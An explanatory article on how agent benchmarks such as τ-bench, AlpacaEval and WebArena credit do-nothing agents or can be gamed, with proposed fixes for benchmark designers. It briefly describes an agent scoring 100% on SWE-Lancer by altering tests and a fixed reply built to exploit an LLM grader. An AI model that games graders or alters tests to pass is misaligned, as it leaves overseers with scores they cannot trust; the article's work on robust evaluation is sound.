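τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. A program then checks whether the database is in the expected state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

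*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight for a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and deny the request. The task has no required text, so the result depends only on the database.

| What the agent does | Database | Result |
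|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains why it can't give a refund | Unchanged | Pass |
| Refuses without looking anything up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Promises a refund but never makes one | Unchanged | Pass |
| Stops without replying | Unchanged | Pass |
| Cancels the booking and pays the refund | Changed | Fail |

The check catches an improper refund, which is the most expensive mistake here. But it can't distinguish an agent that applied the airline's rules from one that did nothing, so making no change earns credit, just as always forecasting "no tornado" does in Finley's table.

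### What a do-nothing agent earns

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, so it scored lower than the agent that stops immediately. The problem is much smaller on the retail tasks, where the GPT-4o agent passed about 61%.

An agent that outputs all the data in the database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks need no change to the database but require a short text such as "4" somewhere in the replies, and a reply with all the data will contain that text.

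τ-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent passes on every one of k attempts. This is a stricter test for a real agent, and GPT-4o's retail score falls to about 25% when k is 8. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% and 6.0% for any k. A measure meant to reward reliability therefore improves its position relative to other agents.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for people who build agent benchmarks. Four of its items concern trivial agents:

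- guessing should not produce the correct answer;
- listing every possible answer should not pass;
- trivial changes should not produce the expected final state;
- the published results should include trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

τ-bench failed all four. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, met the item on published results, because its developers had reported how a search engine performed. A search engine responds to the question, so it isn't a trivial policy in the strict sense used here.

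Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, gave τ-bench's official scorer an empty run and found that it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. They specify that the tasks they counted require no change to the database and no text. Their figure is lower than the earlier 6.0%, which corresponds to about seven tasks. Neither paper explains the difference. The two groups may have used different versions of the task files or run their empty agents differently. Either figure is small enough to ignore when comparing good agents on the retail tasks, but neither applies to the airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent does well.

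### What later versions changed

*SABER* (2025) audited both parts of τ-bench and found contradictory booking policies and unclear instructions, such as an instruction to charge "the credit card" of a customer who has several. Its corrected edition, τ-Bench Verified, keeps the same task coverage. These faults mostly cause good agents to fail, so correcting them does not stop an idle agent from passing.

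Sierra's successor, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025 and added telephone support. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), an agent succeeds when the final database state and the required communications match the task's specification. EvalScope's *τ²-bench*, a documentation page for software that runs the benchmark, includes an airline task much like the refund task. A customer named Emma Kim wants to cancel a booking more than 24 hours after making it, and the agent should refuse. The task's lists of required actions and required information are both empty. The task also has a written criterion that the agent should refuse, but EvalScope's *tau3 bench* shows that in the next version, τ³-bench, the task's score depends only on the database and the communicated information. An agent that says nothing about the cancellation should therefore pass, unless the software rejects its run for some other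 reason.

Another cancellation task, in EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, lists looking up the customer and the reservation as its two expected actions. Neither changes the database. If the task is scored like Emma Kim's, an agent can skip both without losing credit.

Sierra says in *𝜏³-Bench*, its announcement of the 2026 version, that it adopted corrections from outside audits and tightened the evaluation criteria. EvalScope counts more than 75 task fixes. Sierra doesn't mention do-nothing agents in the announcement, and neither organization reports a pass rate for such an agent on the newer versions. The published tasks suggest that the loophole remains for some airline requests, but they don't show how many.

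The phone-support tasks are better at denying credit to an agent that does nothing. *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark, explains that when a problem can't be fixed, the agent is expected to transfer the customer to a human, and the scorer checks for the transfer. But an agent that always transferred the customer would pass every task with an unfixable problem, so designers need to check that policy as well.

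### Safe because inactive

Many safety tests for agents count violations, such as deleting the wrong file or sending private data to a stranger. An agent that takes no action commits none of these, so it gets a perfect safety score. Averaging safety with task completion still gives this agent 50%, because it scores 100% for safety and 0% for completion.

A better measure counts a task only if the agent completes it without a violation. The table shows three invented agents on 100 tasks that each require some action.

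| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a violation | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 70 | 20 | 80 | 55 |
| Careful | 50 | 2 | 98 | 49 |
| Inactive | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The inactive agent has the lowest violation rate but no safe completions. The bold agent ranks first on safe completions, even though it violates a rule ten times as often as the careful agent, because that count doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. If the designer subtracts a penalty for each violation, the careful agent ranks first once the penalty exceeds a third of the credit for a safe completion. With a penalty of one point, the careful agent scores 47, the bold agent 35 and the inactive agent 0.

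τ²-bench counts only safe completions for harms that change its database. If an agent correctly changes one booking but also cancels another, the final state doesn't match and the whole task fails. OSWorld, a test of agents that use a desktop computer, is less strict. Zhu and colleagues report that it checks only the parts of the system relevant to each task, so an agent could do additional damage elsewhere and still pass.

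However, comparing databases can't detect every harm. An agent that told a caller another customer's address would leave the database unchanged. An inactive agent also still gets credit on tasks it should refuse, because doing nothing counts as completing them safely. Requiring safe completion therefore removes credit for inactivity only on tasks that require action.

### A fixed reply that beat a reference model

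When a task has no single correct final state, developers often use a language model to grade it. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the grader compares two replies to the same instruction, one from the system under test and one from a reference model, and picks the better one. The win rate measures how often the grader picks the system's reply, and the length-controlled version corrects for graders' tendency to prefer longer replies. A system about as good as the reference model should score about 50%.

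In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that one fixed reply, designed to exploit the grader and unrelated to any of the instructions, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A system could therefore get a high win rate without reading the instructions, and correcting for length evidently removed only one of the grader's weaknesses. The result doesn't show how an ordinary canned reply would score, or that other high scores on the leaderboard were false.

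Zhu and colleagues found a less deliberate failure the following year in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. Some of its tasks have the reference answer "N/A", and the grading model accepts an empty reply to them. On another task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the grader marked the agent correct for answering 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which totals 53.

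The checklist asks developers to show that a grader is accurate, gives consistent results and agrees with human judges, and to design it to resist manipulation. A newer grading model may well reject the reply from 2024, but it could still have other weaknesses, so developers need to repeat the tests whenever they change the model or its instructions.

Ordinary scoring programs can also reward the form of an answer over its content. Zhang and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its agents collect trade records from an unreliable service, clean them and submit them with a log. The original scorer checked the layout and the agent's description of its work, but not whether the records were right. A submission with no records but a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct records.

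### Running trivial agents before release

The designers could have found most of these problems by scoring a few prepared outputs before testing real systems. Zhang and colleagues use five: a correct submission, an empty one, one with invented content, one full of duplicates, and one whose description contradicts its data. For agent tasks, designers should also score a run of random actions, a fixed refusal, and a reply containing all the available data. An empty run should count as a failure rather than be left out of the average, as omitted answers were in ConditionalQA.

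Testing a scorer can take very little compute. Zhang and colleagues tested τ-bench's scorer without calling a language model. They did the same for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct commands for software tools. They prepared one correct and four faulty answers for each of 400 items, and the scorer accepted all the correct answers and none of the faulty ones. If a model does the grading, testing each fixed reply takes one grader call per item. Random agents take more compute because the designer has to run them in the full environment, preferably several times.

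Testing a benchmark with prepared outputs reveals only the faults those outputs trigger. A bland fixed reply might not have exposed the weakness in AlpacaEval's grader. An empty run would not have revealed the problem Zhu and colleagues found in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark on which an agent could score 100% by altering the tests.

Zhang and colleagues found another fault by running a script with no language model on ComtradeBench. The script scored 96.8, while agents using Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5. The software around the models already retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, so the models had little left to do. The script processes the data, so it isn't a trivial policy, but its score is a more useful warning than an empty run's.

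Publishing these baselines takes only a few lines on a leaderboard. Anyone looking at τ-bench's airline results would then know that an agent that does nothing scores 38%. But publishing the baselines doesn't change the tasks or the ranking, and readers who see only a quoted score may never find them.

### Removing or pairing the tasks

The simplest way to reduce a do-nothing agent's score to zero is to remove every task it passes. On τ-bench's airline section, this would remove 19 of 50 tasks. For an agent that passes half of the tasks, the standard error of its score would rise from 7 to 9 percentage points. The benchmark would also lose its tests of whether agents refuse improper requests, so an agent that paid every refund a customer asked for might score very well.

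Designers may have to remove other tasks too. *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton leaderboard, reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A version without them has only 26 tasks, which is not many for comparing agents of similar ability.

Pairing lets a benchmark keep tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. For each refund that the agent should deny, the designer writes a similar request that it should grant. If an agent must handle both requests correctly to earn a point, it earns nothing by always refusing or always granting refunds. An agent that tossed a coin for each request would still get a quarter of the pairs right on average. Applying the Peirce score to the refund decisions avoids this, because all three policies then have an expected score of zero. Pairing requires writing and checking extra tasks, 19 of them if the designer pairs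 every airline task that a do-nothing agent passes.

### Requiring evidence of the work

A designer can also require evidence that the agent did the necessary work. On the refund task, the agent could be required to look up the booking and tell the customer why the ticket doesn't qualify. This would fail the silent agent, the agent that refused without checking and the agent that promised a refund it never made.

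A designer who requires evidence of the right steps has to anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task. An agent that obtained the ticket's conditions through a different tool might fail despite making a well-informed decision. Checking the agent's explanation may also require a grading model, which has the usual problems of model grading. And an agent that always looked up the booking and then gave the same stock explanation could still pass many of the tasks. Evidence of the right steps is therefore most useful when combined with paired tasks, where an agent that always refuses fails half of the time.

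### Why subtracting the baseline isn't enough

The easiest correction is to subtract the do-nothing agent's score and rescale the result, as researchers do with a chance level found by shuffling. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, so GPT-4o's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = −0.05.

This puts the zero point in the right place but doesn't make the tasks any more informative. Suppose two agents each pass 30 of the 50 airline tasks:

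| Agent | Passed where doing nothing passes (of 19) | Passed elsewhere (of 31) | Pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 19 | 11 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Active | 10 | 20 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0 |

The corrected score is the number of passes minus 19, divided by 31. This is the same as giving 0 points for a pass on one of the 19 tasks, −1 for a failure on one of them, and 1 for a pass on any other task, then dividing the total by 31. The correction therefore penalizes an agent for paying an improper refund. But an agent that looks up the ticket and correctly denies the refund gets the same 0 points as an agent that never replies.

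The correction also leaves the passive and active agents still tied, although the passive agent completes 35% of the tasks elsewhere and the active agent 65%. Publishing the two pass rates separately would show this difference without extra work. The designer would still have to change the tasks or check the passive agent's steps to find out whether it understood the 19 requests it left alone.
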